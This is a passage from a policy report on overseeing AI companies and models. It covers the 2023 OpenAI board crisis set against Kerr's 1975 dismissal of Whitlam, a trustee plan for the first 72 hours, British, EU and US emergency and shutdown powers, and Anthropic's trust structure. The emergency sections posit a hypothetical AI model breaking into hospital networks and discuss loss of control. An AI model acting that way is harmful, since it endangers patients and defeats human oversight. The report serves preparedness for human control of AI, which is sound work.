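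On Saturday an executive told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, or with the company's finances or safety practices. This ruled out most of the explanations that might have persuaded them. The directors also reportedly told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was an arguable reading of a non-profit's legal duties, but a terrible thing to say to employees.

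By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. It said that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. About 500 people signed at first, and by that evening more than 700 of roughly 770 had. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed.

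### Why one decision held and the other did not

Neither Altman nor Whitlam got a warning, because the people removing them feared they would try to prevent it. Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything. Kerr feared that Whitlam would use even 24 hours' notice to have Kerr recalled.

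Let *w* be the chance that a leader backs down when warned, and *G* the benefit of not having to dismiss him. Let *r* be the chance that the warning allows him to block the overseer, and *H* the harm if he does. A warning is worthwhile when *wG > rH*. If *G* and *H* are equal and the leader has a 5 percent chance of backing down, a warning is justified when the chance that it lets him block the overseer is below 5 percent. With a full day's notice, that chance could easily be higher. But Mason had suggested putting the choice to Whitlam in the room, with the dismissal letter ready, and Kerr could have handed it over as soon as Whitlam refused or asked for time. OpenAI's directors could have done the same on their video call by offering Altman leave while an investigator checked the memo.

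The lack of warning therefore can't explain why the outcomes differed. The choice of replacement is a better explanation. Fraser wanted the job and had agreed to written conditions. Murati had accepted the post at a few hours' notice and was working for Altman's return by the weekend, although much of the evidence against him had come from her. The directors needed to know whether she would still serve if the staff rebelled, and they seem not to have found out.

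Kerr's reasons were four pages long and cited events that anyone could check, such as the Senate's votes. Many Australians thought his argument was wrong, but they knew what it was. OpenAI's staff were given one sentence about candour and spent four days guessing at the directors' reasons. The directors may have been protecting their sources, which was a serious concern because the main source was their own interim chief executive. But they could still have published the discrepancy over the safety panel, which they could document without her.

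Money probably mattered most. In Canberra, Fraser's own party was withholding the budget, so he could get it passed as soon as he took office. At OpenAI, Microsoft provided most of the money and computing power, and it sided with Sam Altman after the directors dismissed him.

A simple model shows how much Microsoft's offer changed. Suppose that staying at OpenAI is worth *V(1 − x)* to an employee if a share *x* of the staff leaves, because a half-empty company is worth less to those who remain. A job elsewhere is worth *W*. The employee stays as long as

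*x < 1 − W/V*.

If *V* is 100 and an ordinary new job is worth 40, people stay until they expect 60 percent of their colleagues to leave. If Microsoft promises everyone a comparable job worth 90, they leave once they expect 10 percent to leave. Staff also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. If that cut *V* to 85, leaving would be the better choice even for someone whose colleagues all stayed. The model is an exaggeration, because signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Some people probably signed because everyone else had, and nobody found out how many would have left.

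Finally, Kerr's decision led directly to an election. Whitlam's supporters could put their anger into the campaign instead of obstructing Fraser, and Whitlam himself campaigned. Fraser's coalition won by 55 seats. OpenAI's directors had no outside body that could confirm or reject their decision. Shear's promise of an investigator might have become a substitute if the directors had made it on Friday.

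### Whether either decision was justified

The outcome of a dismissal doesn't show whether the overseer should have acted. A dismissal can hold because the overseer surprised everyone, or fail because the dismissed leader has wealthy supporters.

The 1975 election did not settle whether Kerr had been right, because voters were choosing a government and the winning campaign was largely about the economy. Kerr resigned in 1977 and then lived abroad for several years. Whitlam's biographer, Hocking, argues in *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup* that opinion had moved further against Kerr by the fiftieth anniversary.

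OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

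The finding on process is convincing, and Sutskever's testimony supports it. The finding that Altman did not have to be removed deserves more caution, because the board that commissioned the review had taken office as part of the deal to bring him back, and OpenAI has not published the full report. The summary also implies too sharp a distinction between trust and safety, since directors who cannot believe what a chief executive says about safety checks have a safety problem even if they know of no dangerous product.

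On the public evidence, the directors had good grounds to investigate Altman and probably to suspend him during the investigation. The case for dismissing him immediately was weaker because they had not tested much of their evidence. The facts Kerr relied on, by contrast, were public and hardly disputed, but he skipped an easy step that might have made dismissing Whitlam unnecessary.

### Rehearsing against an opponent

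Twomey calls for "anticipatory war-gaming" of constitutional crises, hoping that officials who have thought them through will avoid them. In a war game of the 1975 crisis, someone playing Whitlam for an hour would probably have telephoned the Senate. In one of the 2023 OpenAI crisis, someone playing Nadella might have thought of hiring the staff, and someone playing Murati might have changed sides.

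The players should include people who want the overseer to lose. Members who rehearse only their own moves tend to assume nobody will respond. Evans thinks senators today would ask for written advice on procedure and somebody would leak it, so a modern Kerr would have to expect Labor's senators to be ready. An overseer should drop any plan that works only if the other side makes a mistake.

### A plan for the first 72 hours

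The plan below is for a trustee body that has decided to remove or suspend a chief executive and already has a quorum, its own lawyer and a short book of draft orders.

| When | What the trustees do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Vote on the order and on the conditions for reversing it. Ask the successor what would make them resign. | A second candidate, in case the answer is worrying |
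| Hour 0 | Two members offer the chief executive a choice between a stated remedy, such as paid leave during an inquiry, and removal. They allow 15 minutes. | Signed papers for both outcomes |
| Within 30 minutes | Serve the order on the company secretary, the bank and the heads of security and computing. Each confirms receipt in writing. | Bank papers that let the successor authorise payments |
| Within the hour | Publish the reasons. The successor speaks to all staff and takes questions. | A statement that the lawyer has checked line by line |
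| Hours 1–4 | Telephone the main funder, the computing supplier, regulators and the largest customers. | A list that gives each call to a named member |
| By hour 12 | Meet team leaders in small groups. Promise in writing that pay, jobs and any planned share sale are safe. | Confirmation that the company can afford the promise |
| Hour 24 | Meet again and compare events with the conditions for reversal. | A member whose task is to argue for reversal |
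| Hour 48 | Announce the outside investigator, the questions and the deadline. | An investigator who has already agreed to serve |
| Hour 72 | Vote again to confirm, change or withdraw the order, and publish the result. | A regulator or other outside body willing to review it |

If the company is publicly traded, the announcement must also comply with securities law, and the lawyer should draft it for release at hour 0 because the news will leak.

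Some of the protection has to be in place years before a trustee order. The charter, or the main funder's contract, could bar the funder from recruiting the company's staff for 90 days after an order and require it to keep supplying money and computing power during that time. In the model of staff departures, this would bring *W* back down towards 40. A funder may refuse these terms once it is powerful, so trustees should ask for them while the company still has a choice of funders.

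The statement of reasons should be short and tied to documents. An invented example:

> On 4 March the chief executive told us that an outside evaluator had cleared the new model. The evaluator had refused on 1 March, and the chief executive had read the refusal. We have suspended him on full pay for 30 days. The finance director will run the company. A retired judge will report on the facts by 3 April, and we will publish her findings.

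It contains one accusation, which he can answer, and lets staff know how long the uncertainty will last. If the trustees cannot write a paragraph like this without exposing a source, they are probably not ready to remove anyone, though they may have enough to begin an inquiry.

The conditions for reversal should separate new evidence from pressure. The trustees should withdraw the order if the evaluator's refusal was forged or their own vote was invalid. A petition is not evidence of what the chief executive said on 4 March. But mass resignations would make the order more damaging, and if the people who keep a dangerous model secure are about to leave, keeping the order could do more harm than withdrawing it. The trustees should decide before they vote how many departures, and from which teams, would change their minds. They should keep the number secret, because publishing it would give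 the organisers of a walkout a target.

Trustees should also decide in advance the minimum they would accept for backing down. By Tuesday night OpenAI's directors had almost nothing left to bargain with, but they obtained an outside review, a seat for D'Angelo and a board that did not at first include Altman. Trustees who had listed their terms on Thursday could also have asked for the full review to be published.

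## Testing whether governments could use emergency powers over AI

OpenAI's directors could not withstand pressure from the company's staff and its main investor. A government is in a stronger position, because it can send police to a data centre and prosecute people who ignore an order. But it needs a law that covers the case, an official authorised to use it, information about the danger, some practice in using its powers, and a check on abuse.

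Suppose that late on a Saturday an AI model running in data centres near London starts breaking into hospital networks, and nobody at its developer can say why. The British minister on duty wants the model shut down by morning.

### Britain's general emergency law

The widest power available to her comes from Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the monarch make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, such as confiscate property or ban a specified activity.

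The Act sets three conditions. First, an emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Second, regulations must be urgently needed to prevent, control or limit the emergency. Third, existing law must be too slow or too weak to rely on. The attack on hospitals would probably qualify as an emergency, because the Act counts disruption to health services as damage to human welfare.

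Ministers have never used Part 2. In 2020 they dealt with Covid-19 through public health law and a new Act that Parliament passed within a week. The third condition partly explains why Part 2 has gone unused, since a government that can find or quickly pass another law has trouble showing that it needs emergency regulations. Part 2 is dormant, but it has not decayed as Canada's disallowance power has, because no government has repudiated it.

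The minister's difficulties on Saturday night would be mostly practical. Someone would have to draft regulations in a few hours, find out which buildings held the model, and reach a person in each who knew how to turn it off. Officials could write most of the regulations in advance, as their predecessors did with the telegrams in the War Book. Part 2 does not help them identify the buildings or the people, because it gives ministers no right to question AI companies before an emergency.

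In September 2025, Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Read literally, that is too strong, since Part 2 would cover an attack on hospitals, but it is a fair description of the stages before an attack. If testers found that a model could carry out such an attack, ministers might struggle to show that an emergency was about to occur. The think tank wanted new powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. It also wanted companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's response.

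### The shutdown power that MPs proposed

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text before the House of Commons on 16 June would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

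| | Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act | The proposed shutdown power |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious damage to welfare, the environment or security is happening or close | An AI system has helped to compromise an important network, and the result could be catastrophic |
| Preparation by data centres | None | Shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister and regular exercises |
| Role of Parliament | Regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them | The minister reports within seven days and tries to arrange a debate |
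| Time limit | 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations | None stated |
| Courts | Can strike down regulations that are disproportionate or breach human rights | The High Court can cancel enforcement action and order compensation |

The proposal provided for practice much better than Part 2 did. A data centre that had rehearsed a shutdown could carry one out on a Saturday night. The proposal's checks on the minister were weaker, however, because the minister could have kept a data centre closed for months without winning a vote. The special route to the High Court was also limited to cases where the minister took action, such as closing premises, against an operator suspected of breaking the preparation rules. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

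Under the June text, the government could use the power only after an AI system had contributed to a compromise of a network. The text also covered only systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so it probably would not have covered a dangerous model that a company was still training in private. Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the power would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but these conditions may have prevented its use in that case.

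The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June, and it reached the House of Lords the next day without the shutdown power (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version of the power there and called it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. It said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The proposal could still become law, but the government's opposition made that unlikely.

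The Cabinet Office is right that location matters. Suppose an attack would cost £10 billion, a shutdown would cost £200 million, and 30 percent of the attack runs from British data centres. If a shutdown order works half the time, it averts 15 percent of the loss, and under the threshold formula it is worth using when the chance of harm is above 13 percent. If exercises raise the success rate to 90 percent, the order averts 27 percent of the loss and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. If the whole attack also runs from Britain, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. A British shutdown order is therefore a good defence against a model running near London but a weak one against a model abroad. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counts more than 520 data centres in the UK, so an attack run from Britain is plausible.

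### What the British government wanted instead

In August the government proposed other powers in the same bill, which would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable or remove equipment they had already installed. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy. A supplier that does not know about an order can hardly challenge it in court, so on this point the government's proposal had weaker safeguards than the one it turned down.

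On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, and penalise those that refuse. She objects that the government introduced it at the last stage for substantive amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. She also worries that companies will keep new models out of Britain, and cites research finding that they had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases there compared with the United States.

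The complaint about scrutiny is a good one, because people accept a power more readily if they have had a chance to argue about it. But inspection and testing would supply the information that Part 2 lacks. Britain has so far relied largely on cooperation. POST reports that in April 2026 the country's AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and judged that the model could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own. The government then wrote an open letter to business leaders, which was a sensible response but depended on early access to the model.

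Even with all these powers, Britain would have little control over the companies. During the June debate, the MP Chi Onwurah mentioned the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A British hospital that relies on an American model could lose access to it because of a US government decision, whatever British law allows. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

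### The European Union

The EU has the most complete set of written powers over AI models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company that provides a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

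Companies' duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Those powers are too new to show how a large American company would respond to an order to withdraw a model.

The Commission would know more than the British minister in the years before a crisis. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice define tiers of risk and estimate when their models will reach them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines for reporting an incident:

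| Rules | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU deadlines, a company that discovered the hospital attack on Saturday night could report it on Monday night and still be on time. The Commission's other powers are slow too. It may hold talks with a company before requesting a measure, and the company has a right to be heard before a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel. These are good protections against abuse, but officials designed them for disputes that last months. The Act does not require the Commission to rehearse withdrawing a model from the EU market in an emergency,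 and a withdrawal would leave the model running elsewhere.

China has gone further in treating AI as an ordinary subject of emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued a guide for generative AI providers, which sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that most Chinese rules still concern harmful content and security, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

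### Old American laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI emergencies, so a president would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Law | What it allows | Difficulty in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950), priority orders | Making a company accept government contracts and fulfil them first | It is better suited to getting a product than to stopping one |
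| Defense Production Act, information powers | Demanding reports and records, and inspecting premises | It yields knowledge but does not stop a model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act (1934), wartime powers | Taking over or closing communications facilities | It needs a war or threat of war, and may not cover data centres |

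The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War, is far readier for use than Britain's Part 2. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders under it each year, so officials and suppliers know the procedure. Congress also has to renew most of its powers every few years, so no one can claim they have lapsed through neglect.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden stretched the Defense Production Act's information powers to make companies report on the training and safety testing of very large AI models. Critics replied that a law about military supply did not authorise the routine supervision of an industry. Courts never settled the question because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the reporting duty. A later president can easily undo an information right that rests on an earlier president's reading of an old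 law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested how far a government might stretch such laws when nothing had gone wrong with a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain.

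Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. The company did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had passed the laws behind such designations mainly to keep out equipment that a foreign enemy might sabotage.

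Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case.

The Pentagon had an arguable point about who should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought, but it could have cancelled the contract and bought another model. The designation went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. A government that can label a company a security risk during a dispute over contract terms could use a shutdown power in the same way, and a company with less money than Anthropic might give in before a court reviewed the case.

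Courts sometimes stop a president from claiming powers that an old law doesn't grant. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 economic powers law does not authorise tariffs, which Trump had been imposing under it for about a year. Because rulings can take this long, courts protect better against lasting misuse than against misuse that achieves its purpose in a week.

### What a government would need to be able to do

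The minister on Saturday night needs more than a law and a responsible official. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose listing the other needs by starting from invented crises and working out what a government would have to do in each, without trying to predict which is most likely.

Choosing crises by hand can skew the list of capabilities drawn from them. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues therefore build their library of scenarios from four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether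 a human approved the decisive action, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or containing computing power. A rater first asks three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario, which act as gates:

- Does it meet a need that the scenario creates?
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
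- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do to others, each on a three-point scale. The scores are never added up, so a government can filter the results by its own priorities, whether it wants only measures with few side effects or cares most about the worst cases.

The pilot rated 13 of 65 capabilities. All but one of them would usually need preparation before the crisis. Governments seemed better placed to improvise against biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle part of the response, than against loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

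If that is right, a government that is good at most things could still fail. In the readiness calculation, each step is independent and works 90 percent of the time. A government's 12 steps would then all succeed only 28 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a trustee body's five steps.

But the figure of 12 is a maximum from a small pilot. The research team assigned the ratings itself and rated no capability more than twice. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the more severe one, which probably increased the number of capabilities that seemed indispensable. The pilot also provides no reliable evidence about the 52 unrated capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe their specific ranking as tentative, and they assume a generally competent government without checking what any real one can do.

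The more useful result may be that mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every filter. Such coordination helps nearly everywhere but seldom solves the problem alone, and it ranked lower when the filter counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that filter, mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32 percent.

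Preparing also takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and allies beforehand. Britain could do this through the process it used in 2026 to assess all 23 of its national response capabilities. But it classes AI as a long-term risk in its emergency planning, and no department is responsible for working out what a sudden AI crisis would require.

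The pilot leaves out triggers, so a minister could use it to decide what to prepare but not when to act. Two other publications cover parts of that gap. In October 2025 the research organisation RAND published an outline for planning a response to loss of control, which covers one kind of threat in depth. In April 2026 Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria and thresholds for deciding when an AI incident should become an international matter. A government could use these to write rules for when its duty officers should alert the minister.

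### Having no power and misusing one

Without emergency powers, a minister may see damage spreading during an emergency and have no lawful order to give. But granting these powers creates a risk of misuse that persists outside emergencies. A minister could shut down a service that embarrasses the government before an election, or threaten to, and claim that the reasons are secret.

In a rough calculation, a shutdown power is worth having only if it is practised. The calculation uses the earlier figures for an attack that runs partly from Britain and assumes a 1 percent chance of one each year. An unpractised power averts £1.5 billion of the loss at a cost of £200 million, so it is worth £13 million a year on average. With exercises, it averts £2.7 billion at the same cost and is worth £25 million a year. If ministers misuse the power in one year out of 20, and each misuse does £300 million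 of damage, misuse costs an average of £15 million a year. That exceeds the value of the power without exercises, but not with them.

All these numbers are invented, and damage to an election has no sensible price in pounds. The comparison still counts against the common compromise of passing a broad power for reassurance and then leaving it alone, which keeps the whole risk of misuse and gives up much of the benefit.

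Equipment that lets a minister turn off a data centre could also let someone else do so, including a hostile state. In the June debate an MP described how Norway and Denmark had found that hundreds of buses imported from China could be disabled remotely. Shutdown orders should therefore go to trained staff who confirm them by a second route, even though this delays the shutdown by a few minutes.

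Refusing to create a power does not remove the risk of misuse, because a frightened or angry government will look for an old law that might fit. The Pentagon found two such laws. Britain's Part 2 is broader than anything Sobel proposed. A narrow law with its own limits gives judges a clearer standard and makes it harder for ministers to argue that they had to stretch another law.

For the hospital attack, such a law could let one named minister order a company or data centre to suspend a specific model for 72 hours. The minister should need reasonable grounds to believe that the model poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm, but should be able to act before any hospital fails. The order would end automatically unless a judge extended it, and the law would forbid using it to obtain contract terms or punish criticism. An independent inquiry would follow every use, as Canadian law requires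 after an emergency. Data centres would practise suspending a model once a year, with the minister taking part by phone.

Suspending one model would disrupt far less than closing a building that also runs systems for banks and pharmacies, so the minister could justify it on weaker evidence. But a suspension would do little about a model running abroad. She would need an agreement with the government of the country where that model runs, including the name of an official there who can be reached at night and on weekends.

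## Testing the oversight bodies of Anthropic and OpenAI

The bodies that oversee AI companies from within have only the rights that charters and contracts give them, whereas a minister who wants a model switched off can send the police. Those rights differ a good deal between Anthropic and OpenAI. If the invented emergency over the water company's control systems really happened two days before a launch, a committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI could order a halt. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the company's directors, most of whom they can choose and dismiss.

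An answer about these bodies is *documented* if it comes from a charter, a filing or an official statement, *reported* if it rests on accounts from journalists, analysts or insiders, and *unknown* if the public evidence does not settle it.

### Where the trust's power comes from

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it thought this legal form was too weak for the decisions it expected to face. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to weigh the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave the trust a special class of stock, now a single Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect directors.

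The trust gained this right in stages and was slow to use all of it. Under the charter that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* analysed in 2024, it could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three of five from that November. Its appointees seem to have first become a majority in April 2026, with four of seven seats, when Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. One of the four, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May, ending the majority after a little over five weeks.

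Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, confirms that the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. It says these directors will form a majority of the board's "authorized members". The phrase refers to seats rather than the people in them, so this remains true when one of their seats is empty.

Accounts differ on whether the trustees can do anything else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the October filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Both may be right. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the company has to warn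 the trustees before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the act, and replace directors who refused.

On the ladder of acts, the trust can therefore advise and change the board, but it has no documented power of its own to delay or halt a launch. In the ladder's invented figures, halting a project was worthwhile at a 2 percent chance of harm, and removing the leaders only at 10 percent. Replacing one director is milder than removing a chief executive, so the 10 percent figure is somewhat too high for the trust. Replacing a director is also slower, because the new director has to understand the dispute before voting on it.

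### What one empty seat does

The seat that Kreps left was still empty on 7 October, more than four months later, so the trust had three directors: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom a group of investors had elected. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so management would have won if the board had split along these lines over a launch.

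Even when the board is full, the trust's majority of four directors out of seven does not guarantee it control. Suppose the other three directors support a launch, and each of the trust's four independently has an 80 percent chance of voting to stop it. All four must agree, so they would stop the launch only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If each had a 90 percent chance, they would stop it 66 percent of the time. With one of the four seats empty, the remaining three could not stop it unless one of the other directors changed their mind.

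In a vote on his own job, the chief executive cannot break a tie if he has a conflict of interest, but a tied motion fails anyway, so three votes out of six would not remove him. If he also had to abstain, the trust's three directors could outvote the remaining two. Trustees should know which of these rules applies before they need it, and should check again now because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter once more just before the share sale.

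The trustees can fix this weakness themselves, since as far as the charter shows, nobody else has to approve the appointment. They may have had trouble finding a suitable person, because many people who understand the industry work for a competitor, a supplier or a large customer. But a trust that kept one vetted candidate in reserve could fill a seat within days, and the delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that the majority matters.

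### The founders' vote

Under the October filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. Other shareholders split the remaining 49.9 percent, however many shares the company issues. The founders also use their share to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. On a seven-member board, the trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three.

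The share has no economic value, so the founders can keep their votes while giving their money away. Each has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders when most of the founders cannot agree. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could direct half the company's votes.

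This arrangement partly protects the trust. An investor who wants faster profits cannot take over the other three seats or push a resolution through a shareholders' meeting. But several founders also run the company, so the people the trust is supposed to oversee hold the largest block of votes outside the trust.

After the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow shareholders' efforts to replace directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. If so, the trust's most important years may be a decade or more away, and the trustees who serve before then have to keep it working without knowing when those years will start.

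### The nominating committee and the employees

Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. This removes a safeguard that might have helped the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

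The extent of the committee's influence on the trust's own choices is unknown. If the committee finds the candidates and the trustees approve whoever it suggests, the committee largely decides who fills the four seats over which the trustees have formal authority. Trustees can avoid this by running their own search, and they can still ask the committee for its opinion. A record of how often they chose someone the committee had not suggested would be good evidence of their independence.

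Employees other than the co-founders will receive Class E shares, which earn nothing and carry votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

On that reading, the trust could lose a serious dispute with the founders unless enough of the staff sided with it. The obvious precedent is discouraging, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023. Employees usually own shares and know their managers, and most will never have met a trustee. But they can also be cautious. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee vote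 would probably depend on whether staff had heard the trustees' reasons before the founders gave theirs, so the trustees have reason to meet staff in years without a dispute.

### Whether shareholders could abolish the trust

The best-known early criticism of the trust, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

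One reported route for bypassing the trustees would need the support of 85 percent of shareholders. The charter that loops examined contains no such override. It allows the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes of shareholder consent. Any such route would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October, so the 85 percent figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

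If it is correct, the effect of the founders' share depends on how the agreement counts votes. If the threshold is 85 percent of all votes, including the founders' 50.1 percent, nobody could abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. To abolish it, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of everyone else's votes. Those votes would be hard to get if thousands of small investors hold the shares, and much easier if a dozen large funds do. Amazon and Google could not contribute much, because their Class N shares mostly carry no vote.

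Another private document, a voting agreement mentioned in the charter, may matter as much. The trust is apparently a party to it, and it could commit the trustees to choosing directors in a particular way. Anybody invited to become a trustee should first read both agreements to check who can remove a trustee, how many trustees make a quorum, and whether the company can amend the agreement without the trustees.

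Under the October filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose if the trust lost its share. That offers some protection, but Anthropic would be back in the position it thought inadequate in 2023, with directors who are allowed to consider the public but answer only to shareholders.

### Who the trustees are

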